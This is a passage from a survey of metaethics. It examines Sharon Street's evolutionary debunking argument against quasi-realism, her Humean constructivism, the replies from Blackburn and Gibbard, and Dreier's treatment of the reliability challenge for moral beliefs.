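5. We may conclude that it pushed them towards the truth only if we can explain why it would have done so, without simply assuming that the judgements we ended up with are true.
6. Quasi-realists have no such explanation.
7. So quasi-realists must conclude that we are probably hopeless at recognising the independent normative truth.
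8. But nobody can accept that conclusion and go on deliberating about what to do.
9. So quasi-realists should stop believing in independent normative truths.

Most of the later debate concerns steps 3 and 5. Blackburn thinks that "the independent normative truth" in step 3 goes beyond anything Ann and Ben agree about. He and Gibbard both reject step 5's requirement that we explain our success without relying on our values. If they are right, realists may want to reject it too. Quasi-realists might instead reply that they do have an explanation, which would make step 6 false. It is also unclear whether a quasi-realist can make sense of step 7, which requires her to suppose that even her deepest values are mistaken.

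Step 4 assumes that all complete and coherent sets of values are equally likely to be correct. Suppose there were a thousand such sets, exactly one of them correct, and that evolution gave us one for reasons unconnected with which was correct. Our chance of having the correct set would then be one in a thousand. Sets of values can overlap, so we might still be right about a good deal without having the correct set. But the odds would remain poor, because there seem to be far more ways of disagreeing with us about nearly everything than of agreeing with us about most things. A critic may reject the assumption because she thinks it much more probable that suffering is bad than that the number of blades of grass on a lawn matters above all else. Street would reply that our sense of which values are probable is also a product of evolution, which brings the argument back to step 5.

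Street argues that Ben can't meet the demand in step 5 by saying that evolution made him care about staying alive, that staying alive is worth caring about, and that evolution therefore pushed him towards the truth at least once. The evolutionary part of this story would be the same if survival had no value. People who cared about staying alive left more descendants because caring made them careful, whether or not they were right to care. By contrast, our ability to notice logs was useful because there were logs to trip over. Ben gets from the story to the truth only by adding his own view that survival is valuable. Creatures who had evolved to value something quite different could add their own view to their own history and conclude that evolution had pushed them towards the truth too.

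Quasi-realists are badly placed to offer anything stronger. A realist who says that our ancestors survived because they perceived moral truths at least believes in moral facts that might help explain their survival. Quasi-realists deny that moral facts have any such role, and Blackburn and Gibbard count this as an advantage of their view. If they said that selection tracked independent normative truths, they would have to give up this advantage and defend a poor scientific hypothesis.

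Step 6 is therefore very plausible if the demand in step 5 is fair, but step 5 is the most doubtful part of the argument. The demand seems fair in the hypnotist case, but there we can check the hypnotist's suggestions against evidence that doesn't come from him. Street has to show that the demand is still fair when nobody could meet it without relying on some value.

### Why reflection does not help

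Street had already argued in 2006 that when people correct some of their values by reflecting, they rely on others that evolution also shaped. Philosophers often compare this process to Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. In 2011 she argues that if evolution gave us badly mistaken values, they will still be badly mistaken after we make them coherent.

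Suppose a man cares about the suffering of his own clan but not that of outsiders. He comes to see that outsiders feel pain exactly as his cousins do, and he can't find any difference that would justify treating them differently. He can make his values coherent by caring about outsiders, by caring less about his cousins, or by deciding that clan membership matters in itself. Most of us think the first change would be an improvement and the second would be dreadful. That judgment relies on our own concern for suffering, and coherence alone doesn't favour either change.

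A defender of reflection may say that good reflection involves more than coherence. The man should also imagine what outsiders go through and find out how his clan's raids affect them. This is sensible advice, but it helps only if vivid awareness of someone's pain tends to improve a person's values. A torturer who vividly imagines his victim's pain may enjoy it more. We think of sympathy as an improvement because we already value it, and evolution helped to make us value it. The quasi-realist therefore can't use reflection to show that our values are reliable unless she may take some of them for granted. Many people would say she may, just as we take some of our memories for granted when we check others. But Street thinks the evolutionary explanation gives us a positive reason to doubt that we started with roughly the right values.

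### Why nobody can believe that she is hopeless at recognising reasons

A quasi-realist could accept step 7 and say that there are independent normative truths but we have almost certainly failed to discover them. Street thinks no one can accept this while deciding what to do, and she explains why by distinguishing two standpoints.

A person who takes the theoretical standpoint sees herself as part of nature, with values that have causes like everything else about her. From the practical standpoint, she asks what she should do and treats some considerations as reasons. She can't give up either standpoint. A scientist who studies the origins of human sympathy still has to decide whether to visit her sick neighbour. According to Street, belief in independent normative truths makes the two standpoints conflict, because it turns the scientist's theory of human values into a reason to distrust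 every judgement she makes about the visit.

Suppose a nurse has to decide whether to tell a patient that he is dying. He has asked her several times and has affairs to put in order, and she counts these as reasons to tell him. She then comes to believe that human beings are hopeless at recognising reasons, so she can no longer rely on her sense that his questions count in favour of telling him. But if she stays silent or tosses a coin because she is bad at recognising reasons, she is treating that as a reason to do so. Asking for advice doesn't help either, because everyone she might consult has much the same evolutionary history, and she would have to judge whose advice she had reason to follow. As long as she is deliberating, she is relying on an ability that she believes she lacks.

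This does not prove that the nurse can recognise reasons. People may be unable to give up a false belief, and needing a belief in practice is not evidence that it is true. Street can accept this, because her argument is only about which of two beliefs a person should give up. The first is that we have some ability to recognise reasons, and nobody can decide anything without believing this. The second is that some reasons would hold whatever anyone valued. The nurse does not seem to need this belief to consider what her patient wants. If the two beliefs conflict given what we know about evolution, it makes sense to give up the second, since we can do without it.

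Quasi-realists will say that Street understates how much they would lose by giving up the belief that cruelty would be wrong even if we all came to love it. For them, this is a moral conviction, and it may be among their firmest. Without it, the nurse could perhaps still decide what to tell her patient, but she could not keep all of her present opposition to cruelty, because part of what she opposes is people becoming cruel and feeling happy about it. The strength of step 9 depends on whether Street's own view leaves room for this kind of opposition.

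Berker raises a different difficulty. He thinks Street treats two arguments as one. The first depends on evolution, and he believes realists can answer it fairly easily. The second concerns how anyone can justify relying on her most basic ways of forming judgements without relying on them in the process, which he considers one of the hardest problems in philosophy. He argues that evolutionary theory adds little to this problem and that giving up realism does not solve it. Step 7 shows why the two arguments are hard to separate. If we are hopeless at recognising reasons of every kind, we are also hopeless at recognising reasons for belief, including any reasons Street has given us to believe the earlier steps. Street can reply that this is only a further sign that some part of the quasi-realist's position has to be given up, but her reply works only if her own position does not lead to the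 same result.

### Street's alternative

In *Constructivism About Reasons* (2008), Street set out the view she recommends. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which a consideration is a reason for a person to do something because the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. No further fact is needed to make the judgement true.

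A woman who must get to Rome at once, but does not know she needs a plane, might judge that she has no reason to board one. Her judgement fails scrutiny when we add that fact to what she already thinks about Rome. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, collects similar standards from Street's paper. A person cannot, in full awareness, judge that something both is and is not a reason for an act. Someone who thinks that only facts of one kind are reasons for an act also cannot knowingly count a fact of another kind as a reason for it.

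Street holds that these standards are part of what it is to judge that one has a reason, not further normative truths that evolved creatures might have failed to notice. If the woman knew about the plane and still denied that she had any reason to take it, Street would say that she no longer judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, whatever she claims.

The judgement about Rome is open to scrutiny as well. If the woman is going there to take revenge on a cousin but cares much more about keeping peace in her family, her judgement may fail, and she would then lose her reason to board the plane. Sankaran contrasts this with John Rawls's theory of justice, which derives principles from a standpoint that assumes citizens are free and equal. Rawls does not require such assumptions to be justified from within that standpoint, whereas Street lets a person test any of her judgements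 about reasons against all the others.

Schwartz and Velasco discuss another of Street's characters, who values counting blades of grass above everything else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street says the character does have a reason to buy one, since this follows from what she values. But Street does not say the character has a reason to stop counting grass, unless that follows from her other judgements.

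On this view there is no gap for evolution to have bridged by luck. Let *J* stand for a creature's normative judgements and *T* for the truths about its reasons. A realist thinks that *T* would stay the same if the creature's history had given it a different *J*. If two histories lead to opposed judgements, at most one of the creatures can be mostly right, and somebody has to explain why we should expect to be that one. Street thinks that

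*T* = *F*(*J*, the non-normative facts),

where *F* picks out whatever withstands scrutiny. A different history would have changed *J*, and *T* would have changed with it. Evolution did push our judgements towards the truth, in a sense, but only because the truth depends on the judgements it gave us. Reflection also becomes useful again. Making one's values more coherent does nothing to bring them closer to an independent truth, but on Street's view coherence with the rest of one's judgements is the standard that a true judgement has to meet.

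On Street's view, if Ann's judgements are coherent and nothing in them counts against kicking dogs, she has no reason to stop. Ben may still have excellent reasons to take her dog away, because his reasons depend on his own judgements, and he may also have reasons to make sure he never becomes like her. But he is wrong if he thinks she has a reason to stop that she is failing to see. Street's view is therefore compatible with much of the nurse's opposition to cruelty, but not with the thought that an ideally coherent Caligula is mistaken about his reasons.

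The function *F* may also be less harmless than it looks. Sankaran asks what determines which judgements follow from which. If the woman's own opinion settles this, she can never be wrong about what her judgements commit her to, and "scrutiny" means very little. If something independent of her attitudes settles it, Street has accepted a standard of the kind she wanted to avoid, and we could ask why evolved creatures should be good at recognising it. Sankaran answers that the practice of the woman's community gives her judgements their content. This puts the standard outside the woman but within human practice. However, it seems to weaken Street's claim that a person's own judgements alone set the standards for her reasons.

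A second worry is that Street seems to be saying that people have reason to do whatever their own judgements support, which sounds like a rule that holds for everybody regardless of what they think of it. Berker points out that Street treats her constructivism as a normative truth that itself depends on our attitudes. This leads to a strange regress. The woman has a reason to board the plane because of her attitudes. This dependence is another normative fact, so it must depend on her attitudes too, and so on without end. Berker allows that the same attitudes might support every fact in the series, so the woman would not need infinitely many attitudes.

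The series matters to the quasi-realist because she firmly believes in independence. If that belief withstood scrutiny in light of her other judgements, Street's theory would seem to imply that it was true for her, and the theory would then be false by its own standard. So even after stating her alternative, Street seems to need her evolutionary argument to show that belief in independence does not withstand scrutiny, because it conflicts with the believer's view that she can recognise some of her reasons. If step 5 fails, there is no such conflict, and the quasi-realist can go on believing in independence by Street's own standard.

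Berker also argues that Humean constructivism is just as exposed to Street's arguments as realism is. Someone who wants to know whether a judgement withstands scrutiny still has to rely on her ability to tell, and she can't check that ability without using it. Sankaran, by contrast, uses a strategy borrowed from Donald Davidson to argue that the role of coherence in Street's theory is enough to answer such challenges. Street does have an advantage over the realist, because on her view the truth depends on the judgements that are supposed to match it. But this advantage only concerns values, and Berker's harder problem is about the reasoning we use on any subject.

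Street acknowledges that an expressivist could give up independence and remain an expressivist. She could even accept Humean constructivism as a first-order view, by planning to act on whatever Ann's values support if she were Ann. But Street doubts that there would be much point in remaining an expressivist. If value depends on our attitudes anyway, she suggests, we might as well say so directly, and then we would no longer need to work out a logic of attitudes. She gives the example of David Lewis's theory, on which something is valuable if we would desire to desire it once we had fully imagined what it was like.

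Lewis's theory is a less secure way out of the dilemma than Street suggests. Berker observes that it makes value depend on our desires, but does not make the link between value and desire depend on them. By the strict test that Street applies to her own view, Lewis would no longer count as an antirealist, and she could ask how evolution enabled us to recognise that link. His theory also does not replace expressivism. It explains what makes things valuable, but expressivists want to know what people are doing when they call things valuable. Ann and Ben can call things valuable without having heard of Lewis or agreeing with him, so someone who adopts his theory still needs to explain what they mean by the word.

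## Blackburn's and Gibbard's reply that moral doubts need moral answers

Blackburn answered Street in an unpublished paper, *Sharon Street on the Independent Normative Truth as Such*, and Gibbard answered her in *How Much Realism?* (2011). Golub (2017), in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, describes both replies as defending our moral beliefs with moral arguments. Neither Blackburn nor Gibbard disputes that natural selection shaped our values. Blackburn adds that culture shaped them too, and he points out that David Hume already thought human sentiments such as gratitude, resentment and love suit creatures in our circumstances and help to keep them alive. But both deny that this history gives anyone a reason to distrust all their values at once.

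### What the generalisation adds

Blackburn uses a schema to restate what Ann and Ben agree about: "*X* would have been wrong even if we had not believed it to be wrong." Ben thinks this is true of kicking dogs. Ann does not, but she may think it is true of deserting a friend in a fight. When both say that there are independent normative truths, they agree only that the schema has at least one true instance.

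He compares them with two minimalists about truth who agree that John said something true at breakfast. One thinks John said that the trains were late, and that they were. The other thinks he said that the milk was sour, and that it was. They agree that, for some *p*, John said that *p*, and *p*. Nobody would conclude that they have both noticed a further thing, the breakfast truth as such, which might differ from anything either of them has in mind.

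According to Blackburn, Street draws a conclusion of this kind when she asks whether evolution pushed us towards "the independent normative truth". Ann and Ben agreed only on a generalisation, but Street's phrase seems to name a single thing, which no creature with a contingent psychology could be confident of finding. Blackburn observes that even Plato, who held that the Good lies beyond the everyday world, thought people could approach it through years of mathematics. Blackburn calls the view that Street attributes to quasi-realists "Cartesian realism", after René Descartes, who wondered whether a powerful demon was deceiving him about everything. A Cartesian realist thinks that all our ways of thinking about morality, however well we use them, may fail to reach the moral truth.

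Blackburn is right that the generalisation does not introduce a new object, but Street does not need one. She can ask how many of our moral beliefs are true, just as we can ask how many of John's remarks at breakfast were true. If we learned that John had been guessing all morning, we would expect few of his remarks to be true, even before checking any of them. Blackburn therefore also has to explain why learning about evolution should not lead us to expect the same of our moral beliefs.

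### From local error to global error

As part of his explanation, Blackburn compares Street's reasoning to the argument from illusion. A straight stick looks bent in water, and a square tower looks round from a distance. The most ambitious form of the argument concludes from such cases that our senses might deceive us about everything. This does not follow, just as the fact that any runner in a race may finish behind most of the others does not mean that they all can. Blackburn thinks Street makes the same mistake when she infers from Ben's admission that he could have had the wrong attitude to kicking dogs that there is a truth all his attitudes might miss.

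Blackburn also distinguishes between judging an imagined change in one's values and doubting the values one has. He is practically certain that happiness is better than misery. He can just about imagine valuing misery more, but he finds the thought painful and supposes that only some catastrophe could change a person that way. Imagining this doesn't make him suspect that misery might be better. Similarly, a sober woman may know that after six drinks she would feel fit to drive, and that she would be mistaken. This gives her no reason to wonder now whether drunk people should drive.

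The comparison with the argument from illusion is unfair to Street, because her argument does not rest only on the fact that people sometimes make mistakes. *Applications in Metaethics* quotes her as saying that "as a purely conceptual matter, the independent normative truth could be anything". For example, someone who thinks that counting blades of grass matters most has not misunderstood the word "matters". Street adds that evolution gave us our values for reasons unconnected with their truth, and we have good evidence for evolution, whereas nobody has evidence for Descartes's demon.

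The reply does help show why Street's assumption that all coherent sets of values are equally likely to be correct is doubtful. A person can say without contradiction that misery is better than happiness, but it doesn't follow that there is any serious chance that it is. *Applications in Metaethics* argues that nobody could justify a set of values against every conceivable rival without relying on some normative judgement, because no claim about what makes something a reason is true just because of what the words mean. The notes apply this to Street's own claims about reasons as well as to the realist's.

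### Judging one value at a time

Blackburn proposes that we find out whether evolution served us well by looking at particular values. He values happiness above misery and thinks he is right to do so. Presumably evolution, with some help from culture, made him like that, so here it pushed him towards a truth. He is also proud of what sympathy he has, deplores the lack of it in others and recommends it to his children. Since he thinks sympathy is good, and can see how creatures like us might have come to feel it, he counts it as another success. He mentions altruism, fairness, prudence and the ability to keep promises and laws as further candidates. He never supposes that natural selection was detecting goodness.

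This procedure can also produce unfavourable verdicts. A woman may notice that she trusts people with foreign accents less, think this unfair, and suspect that evolution is partly to blame. She would then conclude that evolution had pushed her away from the truth on this point. Blackburn says that most of us have a regrettable side, so he is not claiming that whatever evolution gave us must be good. But no one could use the procedure to discover that all her values were bad, because she would need some of them to reach that verdict.

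Blackburn tries to imagine being wrong about sympathy. Friedrich Nietzsche seems to have thought sympathy was bad. He may have meant only a special kind, but if he meant the ordinary kind, Blackburn can see him only as a monster, an oddity or a poser. Blackburn is willing to worry about this for a while, but it would be a moral worry, and he would presumably deal with it by thinking about what sympathy does in people's lives.

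Blackburn compares himself with philosophers who think that an object's colour depends on how it looks to us, and who therefore aren't troubled by the suggestion that evolution may have made us see every colour wrongly. The comparison does not help him much, because quasi-realists deny that our responses determine what is wrong. He would need a different reason to be equally untroubled.

Street would object that Blackburn is assuming what is in doubt. *Applications in Metaethics* describes two arguments that she contrasts to show the problem. In Account A, a person says that there are six chairs, a laptop and a table near her, that evolution gave her the capacity she used to judge this, and that the capacity must therefore be reliable. In Account B, she says that medium-sized objects can injure us, feed us or eat us, so creatures who detected them accurately tended to survive, and that she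 descends from such creatures. Neither account would persuade someone who doubted all perception, but Street thinks Account B gives a person with ordinary beliefs some reason to trust her perception, whereas Account A gives her none. Blackburn's argument about happiness looks like Account A.

According to the notes, Account B may be no better. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history and wonder whether to believe it. Halfway through, a long passage describes how people checked books of this sort and destroyed the unreliable ones. On this view, the passage gives us no reason to trust the book, and Account B gives us no more reason to trust our senses. This seems too harsh. Scientists who relied on their senses might have discovered that evolution had made those senses unreliable in many ways, so it is mildly reassuring that they mostly did not. Blackburn's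 procedure offers some reassurance too, since it could have led him to condemn much more of his character than it did. But Street has a point that the biology contributes more to Account B. Blackburn uses his moral judgement to decide whether evolution succeeded, and the biology only explains how he came to make that judgement.

### The sense in which the worry is a moral question

Quasi-realists can say exactly why they regard the debunking worry as a first-order moral question. For a minimalist, to say that a belief is true is to say what the believer believes. The claim

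*Evolution led us to a true belief about sympathy*

therefore amounts to

*Evolution led us to believe that sympathy is good, and sympathy is good.*

Biologists and historians can investigate the first half of the conjunction, which is about the past, but the second half is a moral claim. To find out how well evolution served us overall, we would have to assess a similar conjunction for each of our other values. A person who wants to know whether our values are mostly mistaken therefore has to judge those values, and she can't do that from biology without at least one moral premise.

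Facts about evolution can still affect what someone ought to think. A man may stop trusting his revulsion at disfigured people when he learns that it comes from an old adaptation for avoiding infection. But in doing so he assumes that a risk of infection might justify keeping his distance and that a harmless scar would not. Someone without any moral views who learned the same biology would not know whether to distrust the revulsion.

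Sinclair and Chamberlain make a related point. A debunker who argues that evolution has pushed our moral beliefs away from the truth must already be assuming something about what the moral truth is, so her opponents may presumably make moral assumptions too. In terms of Street's voyage to Bermuda, the passengers can tell that the wind is carrying them away from the island only if they have some idea where it is. Sinclair and Chamberlain add that this reply is less clearly available against a debunker who claims only that the evolutionary explanation undercuts our evidence. Street could say that she doesn't know where Bermuda is, and that passengers who know no better than she does shouldn't assume they have arrived.

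The passengers would then disagree about whether they may use their charts, given that the charts came from the same unreliable source as their course. This is no longer a question about sympathy or dogs. It is about which of our own judgements to trust, so Blackburn and Gibbard can treat it as normative as well, and take an answer to it to express an attitude towards certain ways of thinking. Blackburn follows Aristotle, who thought that inquiry should start from the opinions people already find credible. This is a reasonable policy, but calling the question normative does not show that Blackburn's policy is the right one. Street's demand for an explanation that doesn't rely on our values is a rival policy, and the case of the hypnotist supports it. Blackburn has shown that she cannot derive her policy from the facts of evolution alone. (A person could also accept all his verdicts about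 happiness and sympathy and still ask why we got so much right, a demand that Jamie Dreier has argued quasi-realists do not face.)

### The three-way choice and Street's own view

Blackburn thinks that if Street's argument worked, it would work against every moral theory. It requires only that contingent causes shaped our values and that we can imagine having the wrong ones. According to him, Street leaves intuitionists, Aristotelians, constructivists and everyone else with three options:

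1. They can deny that evolution or any other contingent cause shaped our moral judgements.
2. They can say that a world in which we enjoyed cruelty to animals would be as good as this one, and that there has been no moral progress since the days of bear-baiting.
3. They can become complete moral sceptics.

He notes that even the gloomier religious traditions avoid this choice. Many Christians believe that sin has corrupted human judgement, but they think people can still see that loving one's neighbour is better than taking revenge. By Street's reasoning, they should ask why evolution would have preserved that particular insight. Appealing to revelation would not help them, because she could ask why evolution should have disposed them to listen to the right revelation. *Ethics and Perception* makes a similar point in reply to Michael Huemer, who argues that realists about ethical intuition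 can answer the sceptic as well as realists about sense perception can. It argues that we need not choose between realism and scepticism about either ethics or perception, because there are more credible positions in between.

Street thinks her own constructivism avoids all three options. Blackburn replies that she cannot use it consistently. If she says that the crueller world is no worse than ours, she has accepted the second option. If she says that it is worse, he thinks she has accepted the independence that was supposed to lead Ann and Ben into scepticism. He also points out that she allows people to correct their values by testing them against one another. She must therefore agree that something can be wrong even if a group approves of it. So she too accepts instances of his schema, and her argument should apply to her.

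This charge depends on an ambiguity in the schema. Imagine a village where everyone approves of bear-baiting. The villagers also think it wrong to torment horses or oxen for fun, and they have never asked why bears should be different. On Street's view, they are mistaken about bear-baiting, because their approval of it conflicts with something they value more deeply. They have a reason to stop that none of them has noticed. This reason is independent of their actual opinion of bear-baiting, but it depends on what follows from their other attitudes.

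Now imagine another village whose people care nothing for any animal. They have thought carefully about their values, and none of those values counts against bear-baiting. Ben would say that the baiting is still wrong and that the villagers have a reason to stop, while Street would deny that they have such a reason.

So Street accepts independence from people's actual attitudes, but not from everything that follows from those attitudes. On her view, a mistake is a conflict between one of a person's judgements and the rest, so only the second kind of independence makes it puzzling how evolved creatures came to have roughly the right values. Blackburn's charge fails because a philosopher can allow for error, even error shared by a whole community, without accepting the kind of independence that Street attacks.

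Blackburn wouldn't help his case by showing that Street accepts some truth that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, she thinks that constructivism follows from every possible set of normative judgements, so even an alien with entirely different values could read her articles and come to accept it. If she is right, constructivism is true for everyone because it follows from each individual's own standpoint. The notes express doubt that it does follow. An alien whose deepest conviction was that an ideally coherent Caligula has no good reason to torture people would have grounds for rejecting constructivism. This is a serious objection to constructivism, but it doesn't show that Street was committed to truths that are independent of everyone's standpoint.

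Street also doesn't have to say that a world of cruelty would be as good as ours. Just as Ben can have reasons of his own to take Ann's dog away, people who care about animals can have strong reasons to prevent such a world and to be glad that bear-baiting has ended. Street can call its end progress by our standards, but she can't say that a fully coherent bear-baiter was failing to see something. Blackburn can fairly count this against her view, but it is less absurd than saying that cruelty is as good as kindness. His three options also leave out her position.

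The main part of his reply does not depend on this charge. He can strengthen the schema to say that some acts are wrong whatever anyone feels and whatever follows from those feelings. Ben would accept this because he thinks kicking dogs is such an act, and the stronger schema would still generalise over particular moral claims. But Blackburn can no longer say that Street shares his problem. He believes that moral truth would stay the same if our attitudes changed, so he has to give some reason to expect our attitudes to agree with it.

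### Gibbard on how much realism to accept

Gibbard concedes more to Street than Blackburn does. He distinguishes two forms of realism, both of which treat some normative facts as independent of our attitudes. A vast realist thinks that normative facts are facts like any other, and that we can know them, as we know about trees and fires, only if our best science includes an informative account of how we came to track them. Gibbard agrees with Street that science offers no such account, and that vast realism therefore leads to scepticism.

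A tempered realist also believes in independent normative facts, but denies that we need an account of this kind to know them. She can still apply many ordinary standards to moral beliefs, and criticise a person whose views are inconsistent or rest on false information. She drops only the requirements that would make moral knowledge impossible for evolved creatures. Gibbard says that quasi-realists should imitate tempered realists, not vast ones. Blackburn identifies vast realism with what he calls Cartesian realism, although Gibbard's definition concerns the standard we must meet to have moral knowledge, while Blackburn's concerns how far away the truth might be. The two definitions coincide if the vast realist's standard is correct and nobody can meet it.

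Gibbard's account of moral judgement helps explain why he thinks the lower standard is appropriate. Golub notes that Gibbard had already argued in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that coherent planning requires us to trust our own capacity to plan correctly. A judge may plan to distrust her own verdicts when she is tired, or when a defendant reminds her of her brother, but she cannot plan to distrust all her planning, because that would be another plan, and she would have to trust herself to carry it out. Street makes a very similar observation about deliberation, but she concludes that we should give up the belief in independence, whereas Gibbard thinks we should give up the demand for an explanation.

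Gibbard may seem to have lowered the standard just enough to meet it. An astrologer who learned that no science could explain how he tracks the influence of the planets could not justifiably reply that astrological facts are of the tempered kind. A defender of Gibbard can answer that the astrologer makes predictions about marriages and illnesses, which are worthless unless something connects them with what happens, whereas normative judgements, on Gibbard's account, are plans and not predictions. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) says that, like a non-naturalist, he does not define normative terms in naturalistic ones, but he claims to have more to say than non-naturalists about what normative meanings are. He developed this account of normative judgement before Street used the dilemma against quasi-realists, so he did not invent it to escape her argument.

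The account makes it unsurprising that we have no sense organ for moral facts. It gives less support to Gibbard's stronger claim that the basic normative truths could not be beyond our grasp. Ann has to trust her planning as much as Ben does, and if their plans are opposed throughout, at most one of them can be mostly right. Needing to trust oneself is therefore no guarantee of being right. Ben can say that Ann's trust is misplaced because her plans allow cruelty, but then he is relying on his own plans, just as Blackburn relied on his own approval of sympathy. (Whether a realist who rejects expressivism could adopt the same relaxed standard is a separate question.)

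### Whether it matters that moral facts explain nothing

Quasi-realists could answer Street more briefly by saying that they give moral facts no explanatory role. If this answer works, Blackburn and Gibbard did not need to argue about how much we may rely on our values. Street asks how evolution could have led us to the moral facts, and the question is pressing if those facts are supposed to help explain what we think or how our ancestors survived. But a quasi-realist explains Ben's belief that kicking dogs is wrong by his upbringing and evolved sympathies, without citing the wrongness of kicking dogs as a further cause, so she makes no explanatory claim about moral facts that biology could discredit.

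Blackburn says something like this near the end of his paper, where he denies that quasi-realism includes either the claim that moral truth lies beyond all our methods or the claim that it explains our moral judgements. But his reply does not depend on this denial, which would be a weak defence as it stands. Robust realists also believe in moral facts that play no causal part in nature, and Street says their view lies "squarely within the target" of her dilemma. They avoid making bad claims about evolution, but then cannot explain why our beliefs should match the moral facts. If quasi-realists say only that moral facts explain nothing, they seem to face the same difficulty.

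The shorter answer therefore needs a further difference between the two views. The obvious one is that robust realists use moral facts to explain what moral judgements are. They think that when Ben condemns the kick, he is trying to describe an irreducible fact, and that his judgement succeeds only if that fact exists. Blackburn accepts Street's criticism of this view, because nothing connects our sentiments with a realm of facts outside nature. A quasi-realist has no such realm in her theory. She explains Ben's judgement by his disapproval and by what moral talk does for people who live together, without needing to mention moral facts.

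Even this claim needs careful wording, because people often use moral facts to explain things. They say that peasants rebelled because their landlord was unjust, or that a slave-owner freed his slaves because he saw that slavery was wrong. According to Sinclair and Chamberlain, quasi-realists hope to vindicate the ordinary assumption that moral facts explain our moral beliefs when things go well. Blackburn allows moral terms in everyday explanations, and Golub reports that Gibbard accepts some causal explanations that mention normative facts. A quasi-realist who said that moral facts explain nothing would give up part of what she set out to preserve. She should say instead that her theory of what moral judgements are does not rely on moral facts.

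Matthew Bedke gives a similar defence, arguing that quasi-realists avoid the problems of robust realism because they make no robust metaphysical commitments. Golub disagrees. He argues that a thoroughgoing minimalist has no stronger notion of fact to contrast with her own, so her commitment to moral facts is as robust as any commitment could intelligibly be. If she says that cruelty really is wrong whatever anyone feels, she can't avoid Street's question of how we came to know this by saying that she didn't mean "really" in the full sense.

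Pointing out that moral facts explain nothing answers Street only if her question was about facts that explain something. But her definition of realism mentions only independence from our attitudes, not explanation. A quasi-realist who says that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels, and that our attitudes don't make it wrong, accepts the words of that definition. If she takes those words at face value, she still has to answer Street's question, even if moral facts explain nothing. If she says instead that Street's "independently" describes a metaphysical relation she never meant to assert, she avoids the argument but concedes that she never claimed independence in Street's sense.

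Blackburn could accept that concession. He says that quasi-realism was only ever meant to earn what we want to keep in everyday thought, not everything the most extreme realist might say. The quasi-realist would still condemn cruelty and refuse to treat anyone's approval of it as a reason to change her mind. She would give up only the claim that she means by "independent" everything a robust realist means. But she would also still believe that most people are right to condemn cruelty and that they would have been wrong if evolution had made them enjoy it. She therefore could not dismiss a request to explain why they turned out to be right merely by pointing out that moral facts have no place in her theory of moral judgement.

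## Whether quasi-realists must explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true

People who raise the reliability challenge accept that most of our moral beliefs are true and ask how evolved creatures came to have them. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, traces the form of the challenge to a sceptical problem that Paul Benacerraf raised about mathematics, where people also seem to know about things that cannot affect them. A quasi-realist might be able to answer the reliability challenge even if she cannot answer Street, or to show that it does not arise for her.

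### What the challenge takes for granted

Suppose a student gets ninety out of a hundred exam questions right. One examiner thinks he was guessing and doubts his answers, so he proves several of them to her. Her colleague has already checked the paper and accepts that ninety answers are right, but asks how the student got so many right. Proving the answers doesn't explain that. It would be explained by the student having studied hard, or having copied from someone who had.

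Debunkers doubt that our moral beliefs are true, so Street does not let realists assume that they are when explaining how evolution led us to them. In the reliability challenge, by contrast, Golub points out that a theorist may use any moral or metaphysical claim that belongs to her view. He thinks this gives the challenge its force, because something seems to be wrong with a theory if it can't explain our success in forming true moral beliefs even after we have granted everything it says about morality. That success can be modest. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, allows that people may count as reliable if the moral beliefs they hold after reflection and discussion are true significantly more often than chance would predict.

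Philosophers disagree about what would follow if a theory could not meet the challenge. Golub lists three possibilities: we might lose our justification for the beliefs, they might fail to be knowledge, or the theory might just be less attractive than its rivals. Discussing non-naturalist realism, Bedke (2014) argues in *No Coincidence?* that if our moral beliefs were true only by cosmic coincidence, that would undermine any justification they had. Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, accepts that the reliability challenge can be a mere request for an explanation, but he thinks the most interesting versions also threaten the standing of our beliefs. The two arguments can therefore reach a similar conclusion. The reliability challenge starts by accepting that our moral beliefs are mostly true, but if nobody can explain why they are, we may have reason to re-examine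 them.

### Beliefs about temperature

Dreier (2012), in *Quasi-Realism and the Problem of Unexplained Coincidence*, compares moral beliefs with beliefs about temperature. People are mostly right that the stove is hot, the bath is lukewarm and the snow is cold. We could explain why someone holds each of these beliefs and, separately, why each is true. But Dreier says we also want to know why so many of our beliefs about temperature are correct, and these separate explanations don't tell us. The satisfying explanation is that our senses respond to temperature, presumably because ancestors whose senses misled them left fewer descendants. This explanation covers all three examples, as well as things nobody has touched yet. Dreier sees no parallel explanation for moral beliefs. He doesn't require one that involves evolution, but Golub reads him as requiring one that is as unified and illuminating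 as the explanation about temperature.

Blackburn's moral defence of sympathy does not explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true, because he assesses our values one at a time. Sinclair and Chamberlain also take beliefs one by one. They say the belief that murder is wrong is true because murder ends lives, and the belief that random violence is wrong is true because such violence causes pain. The student could account for his exam answers in the same way. He picked B for the first question because he likes the letter B, and B was right because Canberra is the capital of Australia. He picked C next because he had just picked B, and C was right because seven is prime. After ninety such entries, we would know why he gave each answer and why each was correct, but we still would not know why he got so many right.

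Blackburn was replying to Street, who questions whether our values are true at all, so his reply can't be faulted for leaving a different question open. Golub adds that the moral defence is not available only to expressivists. A realist can also argue that sympathy is good and that we are lucky to have it.

Minimalism about truth doesn't remove the question either. A quasi-realist might say that she never meant anything grand by calling moral beliefs true, so there is no grand fact to explain. But we can state what needs explaining without using the word "true":

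*For most moral claims p that we believe, p.*

For a minimalist about truth, to say that our moral beliefs are mostly true is just to say that we believe cruelty is wrong, and it is wrong; we believe promises should be kept, and they should be; and so on for most of our other moral beliefs. Golub points out that minimalists apply this view of truth to every subject. If minimalism left nothing to explain about why our moral beliefs are mostly true, it would also leave nothing to explain about why our beliefs about temperature are. Yet that question about temperature makes sense and has a good answer.

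### Dreier's argument that the problem never arises

Dreier nevertheless argues that quasi-realists do not have to answer. In Golub's reconstruction, his argument is as follows:

1. If the attitudes that moral claims express do not face the reliability challenge, then adding new ways to express those attitudes cannot create one.
2. Those attitudes do not face the reliability challenge.
3. So quasi-realism does not face it.

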